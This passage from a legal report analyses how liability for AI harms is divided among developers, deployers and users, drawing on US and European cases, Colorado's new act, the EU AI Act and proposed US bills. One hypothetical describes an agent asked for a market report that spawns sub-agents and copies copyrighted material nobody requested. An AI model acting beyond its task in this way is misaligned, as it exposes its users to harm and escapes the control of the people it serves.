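Developers and deployers have a duty to find out whether an AI system is being used safely. The military test is a better moral standard here than the civilian one, since most organisations that run AI systems can easily learn a lot from their own records. In the triage case, the hospital should have asked how often the model missed sepsis among its own patients, and it can't excuse itself by saying that no report reached anyone. The developer should have asked how much checking its customers were doing, because it relied on that checking.

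Each party's duty to supervise is limited to what it can control. The hospital manages the nurses, so it has to make sure they have the time and training to disagree with the model. A developer has authority over its own engineers and any model it hosts, but not over the nurses. The duty should continue when someone new takes charge. International courts have refused to convict commanders for crimes that troops committed before the commander took over. Buchan and Tsagourias criticise this and argue that a new commander who learns of past crimes involving a weapon should have to fix or withdraw it. A manager who inherits a triage model and a file of complaints about it should have the same duty.

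Yamashita's judges spoke of measures within the commander's power. Murphy objected that Yamashita's enemies had destroyed his control. That objection doesn't excuse a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the developer gives up control by choice. It has to investigate and supervise the model before release, and it deserves blame if it releases a model that it had good reason to think would need stopping.

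A hospital that switches the triage model off completely at the first error may cause more deaths than it prevents, if the model saves many more patients than it misses. The appeal judges in Bemba were right that a person in charge need not take every conceivable measure. Restoring full nurse review for patients on the drug would be a reasonable first step, and the hospital could probably arrange it on the day it learned of the problem.

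## Negligence and product liability in AI cases

The injured patient in the triage case wants compensation for her $1,000,000 loss. She can bring two main kinds of claim, neither of which requires her to prove a crime or an intent to hurt her. For negligence, she has to prove that a defendant behaved carelessly, and for product liability, that a defendant sold something defective. The hospital sold no product, so she would sue it for negligence. She could try both claims against the developer.

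### The steps of a claim

To win a negligence claim in a common-law court, the claimant must succeed at each of five steps, usually by showing that the facts she relies on are more likely true than false.

- Duty: The defendant must have owed the claimant reasonable care. A hospital owes it to its patients. A developer may have a contract only with the hospital, but that doesn't defeat a claim for physical injury. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a car maker owed care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer, because a badly made car was likely to injure whoever drove it.
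- Breach: The defendant must have taken less care than a reasonable company in its position. For a developer this is usually about testing and disclosure, and for a deployer about where it uses the system and who checks the output.
- Factual cause: The injury would not have happened without the breach.
- Scope of liability, often called proximate cause: The injury must be of the kind that made the conduct careless, which the mountaineer's unrelated injury in *SAAMCO* was not.
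- Damage: The claimant must have suffered a real loss. If a nurse catches the sepsis in time, the patient has no claim, however badly the developer behaved.

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must prove a defect instead of a breach of duty. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, as a corrupted copy of a model would. It has a design defect if the design is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker doesn't properly warn users of a danger. Liability for defects is strict in many US states. In practice, the tests for design and warning defects depend so much on what was reasonable that the claim often looks like negligence.

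Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that American courts have often refused to treat software as a product because they see it as supplying information and ideas. Claimants must then rely on negligence. The European Union's new product liability directive avoids this problem by counting software as a product. Software inside a car is easier to classify in any jurisdiction, because a car is obviously a product.

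### Benavides v. Tesla: misuse that the maker could foresee

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla was the developer, while McGee was the user and effectively also the deployer, since he chose where to switch Autopilot on.

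In its pretrial order, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) set out Florida's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.

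Under the first test, a manufacturer is partly responsible for foreseeable misuse. Tesla's manual told drivers not to use its automatic steering on city streets, but the software allowed it. The plaintiffs argued that this was a defect, and that Cadillac's rival system already limited where drivers could use it. They also criticised Tesla's driver monitoring for checking for hands on the wheel instead of eyes on the road. McGee had a hand on the wheel when he crashed. Finally, the plaintiffs complained that the car failed to brake.

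Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. A later act by someone else can end an earlier party's liability as an intervening or superseding cause, but generally only if the act was so extraordinary that the earlier party had no reason to guard against it. Careless driving isn't extraordinary, and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. The court held that an injury can have several proximate causes and left the question to a jury. That seems right, because the maker of a system that encourages inattention should expect it.

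The stronger defence is about factual cause. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that cars designed to brake for objects outside their lane could brake for phantom threats and get hit from behind. These are good answers to the complaint about braking but less persuasive on the other two, because the plaintiffs argued that a driver without Autopilot on that road, or with a camera watching his eyes, would probably have been looking ahead. It is hard to know whether McGee would have been, since he may simply have been a reckless driver.

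The court's treatment of warnings matters to any developer that relies on its documentation. A maker has no duty to warn of obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that everyone knows driving without looking is dangerous. The court thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a crash, which is less obvious. In Tesla's own survey, nearly 7 percent of respondents thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. The messages on the car's display included instructions to pay attention but not what could happen if drivers didn't, so the court considered them instructions rather than adequate warnings.

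The manual did mention serious injury and death, but McGee never read it. Under Florida law that normally defeats a claim, because a better warning in the same place would have gone unread too. The claim can survive if the maker delivered the warning in a way that kept people from reading it. The plaintiffs' expert said that the manual, which existed only in electronic form, was hard to access, and the court let the claim go to trial.

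In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee wasn't a defendant and will not pay his share of about $86.4 million, according to Reuters (2025). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. It didn't divide that sum between Tesla and McGee, because punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct.

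The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. Business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla in July, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Even if the liability verdict survives, it is one jury's view of one crash, and Tesla has settled other cases, including another death suit (*Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, Carscoops, 2026).

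### Garcia v. Character Technologies: makers of components

Tesla built both the car and its software, but many AI products contain a general model from another company. The law holds the company that assembles a product responsible for the whole product, including parts made by other companies. In *MacPherson*, Buick had bought the faulty wheel from a supplier, and the court still held Buick responsible for not inspecting it.

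Under the usual American rule, the maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in fitting the part into the product and the combination was defective. For example, a steel company isn't liable merely because someone made a defective ladder from its sound steel.

It is hard to say when a general model is defective in itself. A brake pad that fails one time in fifty is defective in any car, but a model that gets one medical question in fifty wrong may still be excellent for drafting letters. Whether its error rate is acceptable depends on what the deployer builds with it. The developer's role in integrating the model into a product is therefore likely to matter more than whether the model itself is defective. A developer that only sells access resembles a company that only supplies steel, while one whose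 engineers help a customer design its triage tool has taken part in the integration.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. She alleged that the underlying model had begun at Google, where the app's founders used to work, and that Google had contributed technology and helped integrate it.

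In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including product liability claims against the app maker and claims against Google as a component maker and as an aider and abettor. She distinguished the app's design from the ideas the chatbot expressed, and allowed product claims about the design. Mukherjee and Chang recount that she was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected.

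This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so nobody had yet tested Garcia's allegations. In January 2026 the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had participated enough to be liable, and the settlement doesn't show what share of the responsibility either company deserved.

### Answering for an agent

An employer that did nothing wrong still has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. More generally, a principal can be liable for the acts of an agent, someone who has agreed to act on the principal's behalf and under its control. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish three grounds for liability: fault, the ability to prevent harm, and benefit from the activity. Employers' liability fits the last two well, because an employer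 chooses, trains and supervises its staff and profits from what they do.

If courts treat an AI system in a similar way, the obvious principal is the deployer. It gives the system its task, decides how much freedom it has and benefits from the work. The developer's position is more like that of the college that trained the employee. (When a developer runs its own chatbot for the public, it is also the deployer and gets no such distance.)

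In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline was as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website. The tribunal decided the case on the merits and awarded about 800 Canadian dollars, but its decision doesn't bind other courts. It also found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so strictly speaking the airline was liable for its own negligence, not in the way an employer is liable for an employee's actions. Nobody sued the chatbot's developer.

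Schneier would go further. He thinks AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way, because companies would otherwise have a reason to replace staff with software to escape liability. In the triage hospital, when a nurse carelessly misses sepsis, the hospital has to pay as her employer, even if its managers did everything right. If a model does her job and misses the same case, no employee at the bedside has been careless, so the patient has to find fault with a manager's decision instead.

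The analogy has legal and practical problems. Mukherjee and Chang note that an AI system can't be an agent in the legal sense because it can't consent to anything or owe duties. And an employer is liable only when the employee has done wrong, but software has no duty to breach. A court could instead ask whether the same mistake would have been careless if a nurse had made it. That test is workable for a missed case with obvious symptoms, but less so for a model that looks for patterns no nurse could see.

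### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as agent

Agency law can also make a developer liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Every application failed, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. Workday argued that it wasn't an employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that this theory depends on the allegation that Workday's customers had delegated to it part of the job of choosing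 whom to reject. The judge thought that treating software decisions differently from human ones would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws" (quoted by Epstein Becker Green).

This reasoning wouldn't apply to every supplier. A company that sells a tool to rank job applicants is in Workday's position, but the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants hasn't taken over any decision. The developer of a general chatbot is probably closer to the spreadsheet maker, even if a recruiter pastes CVs into the chatbot and asks for the best five.

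Mobley's surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without a good enough business reason, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone at Workday intended to discriminate. In May 2025 the judge let him represent other applicants aged 40 or over on the age claim, and he filed a third amended complaint in March 2026. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary read a June 2026 ruling as a sign that vendors can't escape liability merely because somebody else makes the final hiring decision. These rulings were preliminary. No court has found that the software discriminated, and the rulings don't establish how an employer and a vendor would divide the damages if both were liable.

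### Rulings against developers of general models

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its search results. For some searches, they linked two related Munich publishing companies to subscription traps and other dubious practices, apparently by mixing them up with other firms. The Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop showing these claims in a judgment dated 28 May 2026.

A German court held Google directly responsible for its AI-generated search summaries. German law had treated search engines as indirectly responsible for the pages they list, so they had to act only after somebody notified them of a clear violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that the summaries contain new statements, some of which appear in none of the cited pages, and that Google introduced the system and controls its algorithms. Google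 argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the summary read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That conclusion is too broad to draw from an interim injunction that Google said it would appeal. The order also required Google to stop repeating the claims but did not award damages, and German law doesn't require fault for such an order. But other German courts have ruled similarly. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok, and in May 2026 an appeal court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to Germany's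 highest civil court.

An American court reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, realised that it was wrong and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia state judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, a win without a trial. She relied on ChatGPT's warnings about errors and found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had lost anything. Differences in the facts help reconcile the two outcomes. OpenAI had displayed warnings and its one reader was sceptical, whereas the Munich court saw no warning and Google's readers were the general public.

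Google, xAI and OpenAI each ran their own services in these cases, so the rulings give little guidance on the liability of a developer whose model causes harm in another company's product. The claim against Google in *Garcia* came closest to raising this issue, but it ended in a settlement.

### Reading fault from the system's behaviour

Claimants often struggle to prove what a developer intended or could have foreseen, especially when an AI agent has chosen its own steps. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for copying, and the developer says it sold a general tool.

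Their proposal, "operational agency", would let a court use the system's observable properties as evidence about the people behind it. They suggest three:

- Goal-directedness, meaning what the system actually pursues, stands in for intent.
- Predictive processing, meaning what the system could anticipate, stands in for foresight.
- Safety architecture, meaning the limits and checks built into the system, stands in for the standard of care.

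A court would then draw a graph of who and what influenced the outcome and use it to divide culpability among developers, companies that fine-tuned the model, deployers and users. The AI system would have no legal personality and would bear no share of the culpability.

One of their examples shows where this could help. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. Its sensors had detected and tracked her, but its software misclassified the collision and started a standard manoeuvre for getting off the road. No driver made that decision, but a court could still examine the safety architecture and ask why the car would move before establishing where the pedestrian was. For a triage model, a court might ask whether the model's confidence scores fell for patients on the drug, and whether it ranked them anyway.

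The proposal is weakest where it moves from the system to a particular person. In earlier work, Mukherjee and Chang argued that human and machine contributions become "irreducibly entangled" in systems like these. If so, the same observed behaviour could come from the developer's training, the deployer's instructions or the user's prompt, and a graph drawn afterwards may show only the expert's guess. A system's ability to predict a danger also doesn't show that anyone at the company predicted it.

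Defenders of the idea can partly answer this objection, because an expert can often run the model with the developer's default settings and then with the deployer's, and compare the results. If the dangerous behaviour appears only under the deployer's instructions, that is useful evidence. The comparison won't work if the model has changed since the harm or if the behaviour is too rare to reproduce. The safety architecture is the most promising of the three proxies because it consists of engineers' design choices, and in product liability cases courts already consider whether a better design was available. Using the other two risks treating the machine's apparent aims as the company's.

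### The triage patient's claims

Both the developer and the hospital owed the patient reasonable care, and her injury is a real loss. The dispute would be about whether either of them failed to take that care and whether that failure caused her injury.

| Claim | The developer disclosed the weakness deep in the manual | The developer hid the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The model could have sent every patient on the drug straight to a nurse | The same |
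| Inadequate warning | Arguable, since the text was accurate but hard to find | Strong, since there was no warning to read |
| The hospital's cut as an intervening act | A possible defence if the hospital read the figure and cut review anyway | A weak defence, since the hospital didn't know about the danger |
| Negligence by the hospital | Strong, since it had the figure and removed the check | Arguable, since it still removed nine tenths of the checking on a fallible model |

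The design claim may be the patient's best one against the developer, though people who focus on disclosure could easily miss it. The claim doesn't depend on who read the manual. Sending patients who take the drug to a nurse is equivalent to stopping Autopilot on roads it can't handle, and it would cost little if the model already has each patient's medication list.

The hospital has a weaker excuse than McGee had for not heeding the warning, because it is a professional buyer that could have assigned somebody to read the documentation. The cut in nurse review would help the developer only if it was hard to foresee, and a developer that advertised its model as a way to save nurses' time could hardly claim that it was.

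The need to prove factual cause could have the odd result of defeating the patient's claim against the hospital even though its decision was careless. Suppose, as before, that a nurse catches eight in ten of the model's misses when she hasn't seen its ranking, but only four in ten when she has. If the developer had sent the patient straight to a nurse without a ranking, the nurse would probably have caught the sepsis, so the patient can prove that the design caused her injury. If the hospital had kept its old rule, the nurse would have seen the reassuring ranking first and would probably have missed the sepsis. The 40 percent chance that she would have caught it falls short of "more likely than not", so the claim against the hospital fails.

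She could respond to this problem in two ways. She could seek compensation for losing a chance of a better outcome, which some courts allow, and which here would be 40 percent of $1,000,000, or $400,000. She could also argue that the hospital's mistake included showing nurses the ranking before they had examined the patient. The averages matter less if there is evidence about her own case, such as a high fever on arrival that almost any nurse would have noticed.

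## Statutes and contracts that fix or shift the division

In a negligence or product defect lawsuit, a court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer only after the harm has happened. A legislature can set the division in advance by statute, and the two companies can set their own by contract. Either way, the division depends heavily on what the developer said its system was for.

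### Colorado's rules for developers and deployers

Colorado's SB 26-189 expressly divides liability between developers and deployers. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces a 2024 AI act (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Most of the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made on or after that date (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed text, 2026).

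The act covers technology that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if that output materially influences an important decision about someone. Decisions about jobs, loans, homes, insurance, education, health care and essential public services all count. An output has material influence if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking applicants. An employer therefore can't avoid coverage just by having a manager make the final choice.

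Under the act, a developer is a business that supplies a covered system commercially, builds a component meant for one, or deliberately changes another system so that it becomes one. A deployer is a business that uses a covered system. The definition of developer excludes companies that build a system only for their own use, so an employer that builds a hiring tool for itself is a deployer but not a developer. It also excludes a component maker that doesn't actually know that someone has built its component into a covered system. This second exclusion is questionable because it gives model developers a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

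A developer must give each deployer:

- the system's intended uses, and any uses it knows to be harmful or inappropriate
- the categories of data used to train the system, as far as the developer knows them
- the system's known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for using and monitoring the system and for having a person review its output
- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to the people affected

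The developer must also notify deployers of important updates and keep records for three years. Its disclosures must be "reasonably understandable to a deployer", which would count against a company that hid a serious defect deep in a manual. The triage developer would mostly escape these duties, because the act exempts medical devices overseen by the federal drug regulator and most uses of AI by hospitals operating in Colorado. A bigger weakness is that developers must disclose only "known" limitations, so one that never tested its model on older applicants has no such limitation to disclose, and the act doesn't require it to run the test.

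Deployers must tell people that they are using such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's part in it. The person can then ask the deployer to correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to provide human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the result and must look at the underlying evidence, not simply default to the output. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties of developers and deployers to disclose, keep records and offer review. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing them.

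People who suffer discrimination can still sue under older Colorado laws, and section 6-1-1707 requires courts in those cases to divide liability among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The section doesn't make either company liable for the other's share, though existing law may. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for" and the system materially influenced the decision.

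The section also voids any contract term that makes one company bear liability for the other's discrimination. An exception applies to a developer that made its required disclosures and whose customer used the system in an unintended way. Companies can still insure themselves, and their other commercial terms remain enforceable.

### One hiring tool, two uses

Suppose a developer sells a tool that scores job applicants, and its documentation says it is for shortlisting people for warehouse jobs. The model marks down long gaps in employment, which lowers the scores of people who stopped work because of a disability. The developer saw this in testing and told nobody. A retailer in Denver uses the tool for its warehouses, notices that hardly any disabled applicants reach an interview, and does nothing. A disabled applicant wins a discrimination claim, and the court sets her damages at $100,000.

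The retailer used the tool as intended, so the court has to compare the two companies' fault. If the court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer for hiding the flaw, the developer's share is $60,000 and the retailer's is $40,000. A contract clause requiring the retailer to cover the developer's $60,000 would be void.

Now suppose the retailer uses the same tool to decide which managers to lay off, although the developer never offered it for that. The flaw lowers the score of a manager who was off work for a year, and she wins the same damages. The developer isn't liable under the section, so the retailer bears the whole $100,000.

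That would be fair if the tool had failed because laying people off differs from hiring them, but here the same hidden flaw caused both injuries. The developer escapes the second claim because its customer broke a limit that had nothing to do with the flaw. The developer loses fairly little by staying silent. It can't make the retailer pay for its legal defence, because the exception for indemnities covers only developers that made their disclosures. The manager can still try to sue it under other laws, such as product liability. The sentence that protects the developer doesn't require disclosure, though a lawyer might argue that the rule does, because the subsection on deployers mentions unintended uses only where the developer complied with its disclosure duties.

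A developer might be tempted to describe the intended use very narrowly. If the manual tells recruiters to spend ten minutes on every application, hardly any customer will use the tool as documented. The section limits this tactic by also counting any use the developer marketed, whatever the manual required. If a salesperson promised that the tool would replace recruiters, the developer would be answerable for hurried use. Florida's product liability law is still stricter on this point, since under it Tesla had to answer for misuse it could foresee.

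Colorado's act may also make it easier to sue a vendor. Under the act a developer "may be held liable" for discrimination, whereas the applicant suing Workday had to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. But the act creates no new right to sue, so a developer could argue that it is liable only where older law covered it.

### When a European deployer becomes the provider

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties by role. It enforces these duties mainly through fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It doesn't give injured people a right to damages.

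Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and for triage in emergency care. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control are relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. If the developer's instructions called for a nurse to check every case, the triage hospital would probably breach this article by cutting nurse review.

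Under article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a retailer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system conforms to the act, just as the maker of a hiring tool must. In Colorado the same retailer would probably remain a deployer, because it uses the system only internally.

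The chatbot's original developer stops being the provider of that system, but it must still give the retailer information and technical access unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This rule puts responsibility on the company whose decision created the risk, but the retailer may be unable to perform its new duties, because it can't document how another company trained the chatbot and the developer may not have to help. A careful retailer will probably buy a purpose-built tool instead, though a careless one may never find out that it has become a provider.

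The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build on their models. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that fine-tunes such a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, a threshold few hospitals or retailers would approach.

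### Compensation in Europe

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, injured people can claim damages without proving carelessness, because liability is strict. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and nobody supplies it commercially.

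She would also get help with proof. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows they are likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

If a developer supplies a defective model and a software firm builds it into a triage product, both are jointly and severally liable, so an injured patient can collect the full damages from either. Using the product doesn't by itself make a hospital a manufacturer, so the patient would sue it under national negligence law. The developer can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the hospital, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share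 of the compensatory damages.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. EU or national safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. If the developer of the triage model had considered only adults, a hospital that retrained it to rank children might meet this test. The hospital could still escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product its change did not affect. This would be hard to prove for a neural network, since retraining can change its behaviour on any input.

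| Law | How a deployer can take on the developer's role | What happens to the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | It changes what a system is for and supplies it to others | It no longer counts as a developer if an unaffiliated company changed the intended use |
| EU AI Act | It rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another system into one | It is no longer the provider of that system, but usually has to cooperate |
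| EU Product Liability Directive | It substantially modifies the product and then sells it or puts it into service | It stays liable unless it shows that the defect probably arose later |

The directive wouldn't help the rejected job applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination by itself.

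The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have filled part of this gap. It covered fault-based claims against deployers as well as developers, and it could have applied to discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the harm, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would also have presumed that the breach caused the output. The company could have rebutted that presumption, and the claimant would still have had to show that the output caused her loss.

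This presumption could have helped an applicant whom a system rejected automatically, but it would have done little for the triage patient's claim against the hospital. The hospital's fault was cutting nurse review, which affected what happened after the model ranked her but not the ranking itself. The Commission's draft also excluded harm that a person caused after considering a system's advice, on the theory that causation is no harder to prove there than in cases without AI. That seems too optimistic, since the patient would have trouble proving what a nurse would have noticed after seeing the model's ranking.

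### Bills in the US Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law that divides liability for AI harms. The Trump administration mostly prefers to rely on existing law, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. That approach leaves judges to decide between developer and deployer with few precedents.

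Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to extend the main federal hacking statute to AI agents. Roll Call reported that Hawley, when he announced the plan, said it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators had introduced their bill by 1 October 2026. The bill would create both criminal and civil liability.

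According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would apply different tests to operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

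On that description, the developer's test is closer to negligence than to recklessness. Leading developers measure their models' hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it, and most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. A deployer that never looked into what its agent might do could have a better defence than the developer. The main legal problem with the 2026 intrusions is that nobody at the companies intended them, and the bill would address that. But Murphy has said that executives could face prison, which is a severe penalty for failing to take reasonable precautions. Johnson quotes a former Justice Department official who doubts that changing the hacking statute would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

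Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft for comment on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Contracts protect third parties least because they never agreed to them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the draft's aim as helping harmed people obtain damages.

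An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would settle the argument over whether software is a product. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. It would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, and foreign developers would have to name a US agent to receive legal papers, according to the committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

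Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would give both developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The act would displace some state AI rules but might leave general consumer protection law mostly intact. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes another bill, which Senate negotiators drafted in September. It combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws. If Congress passed a similar bill, it might override Colorado's division of fault.

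### The industry's case against strict liability

The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI. People in the industry object that the developer of a general model can't control what others do with it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, argued this in 2024 against a California safety bill. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can be used in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and thought lawmakers should regulate the bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that developers would stop releasing technology if they were liable for bad uses of products others built from it. The bill required reasonable care, so their objection applies more strongly to strict liability, which doesn't depend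 on fault.

Other arguments support the industry's side. A developer that publishes a model's weights earns nothing from most of its users, so it can't spread the cost of injuries through its prices. A large company may be able to insure against unpredictable claims that could drive a small rival out of the market. Deployers might take less care if someone else always paid. Several Republican senators also argue that heavier regulation would help China, although American liability could also apply to Chinese developers that sell in the United States.

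These are good arguments against making a developer pay for everything anyone does with its model, but they are much weaker against strict liability for defects. The maker of a motor that catches fire in normal use has to pay for the damage even if it was careful, and motor makers have stayed in business. Under the European directive, a developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But strict liability doesn't make it easier to decide what counts as a defect in a general model.

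### How contracts move the cost

Companies rarely wait for a court to decide who pays. A contract for an AI service usually deals with liability in four places:

- A usage policy lists what the customer may not do, and lets the developer suspend a customer that does it.
- A warranty is a promise about the product. Developers often promise very little and supply the model "as is".
- A cap limits what one company can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the past year.
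- An indemnity clause makes one company bear the other's liability to outsiders.

Suppose the triage hospital pays $150,000 a year for the model, and a court orders the developer and the hospital to pay the patient $500,000 each. The hospital then sues the developer for breaking a warranty about accuracy. If the contract caps claims at one year's fees, the hospital recovers at most $150,000. If it recovers the full $150,000, the developer pays $650,000 in total and the hospital $350,000. If the contract instead requires the hospital to indemnify the developer, the hospital bears the full $1,000,000.

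The patient receives the same amount either way, because a contract she never signed can't take away her rights. The European directive states this rule expressly. An indemnity doesn't protect the developer if the hospital goes bankrupt, since the developer still owes its share to the patient.

Indemnities can put the cost on a company that could not have prevented the harm. A small clinic that signs a large developer's standard terms may have to pay for a defect that only the developer could have found. Colorado's ban on some indemnities is a sensible response, but it applies only to discrimination claims, so it wouldn't protect the clinic from a claim over a missed infection.

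Other indemnities put the cost on the right party. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers against copyright suits over the output of its AI tools. This is reasonable because the companies that trained the models chose the training data. The promise covers only customers who keep using Microsoft's content filters, which gives them a reason not to switch the filters off.

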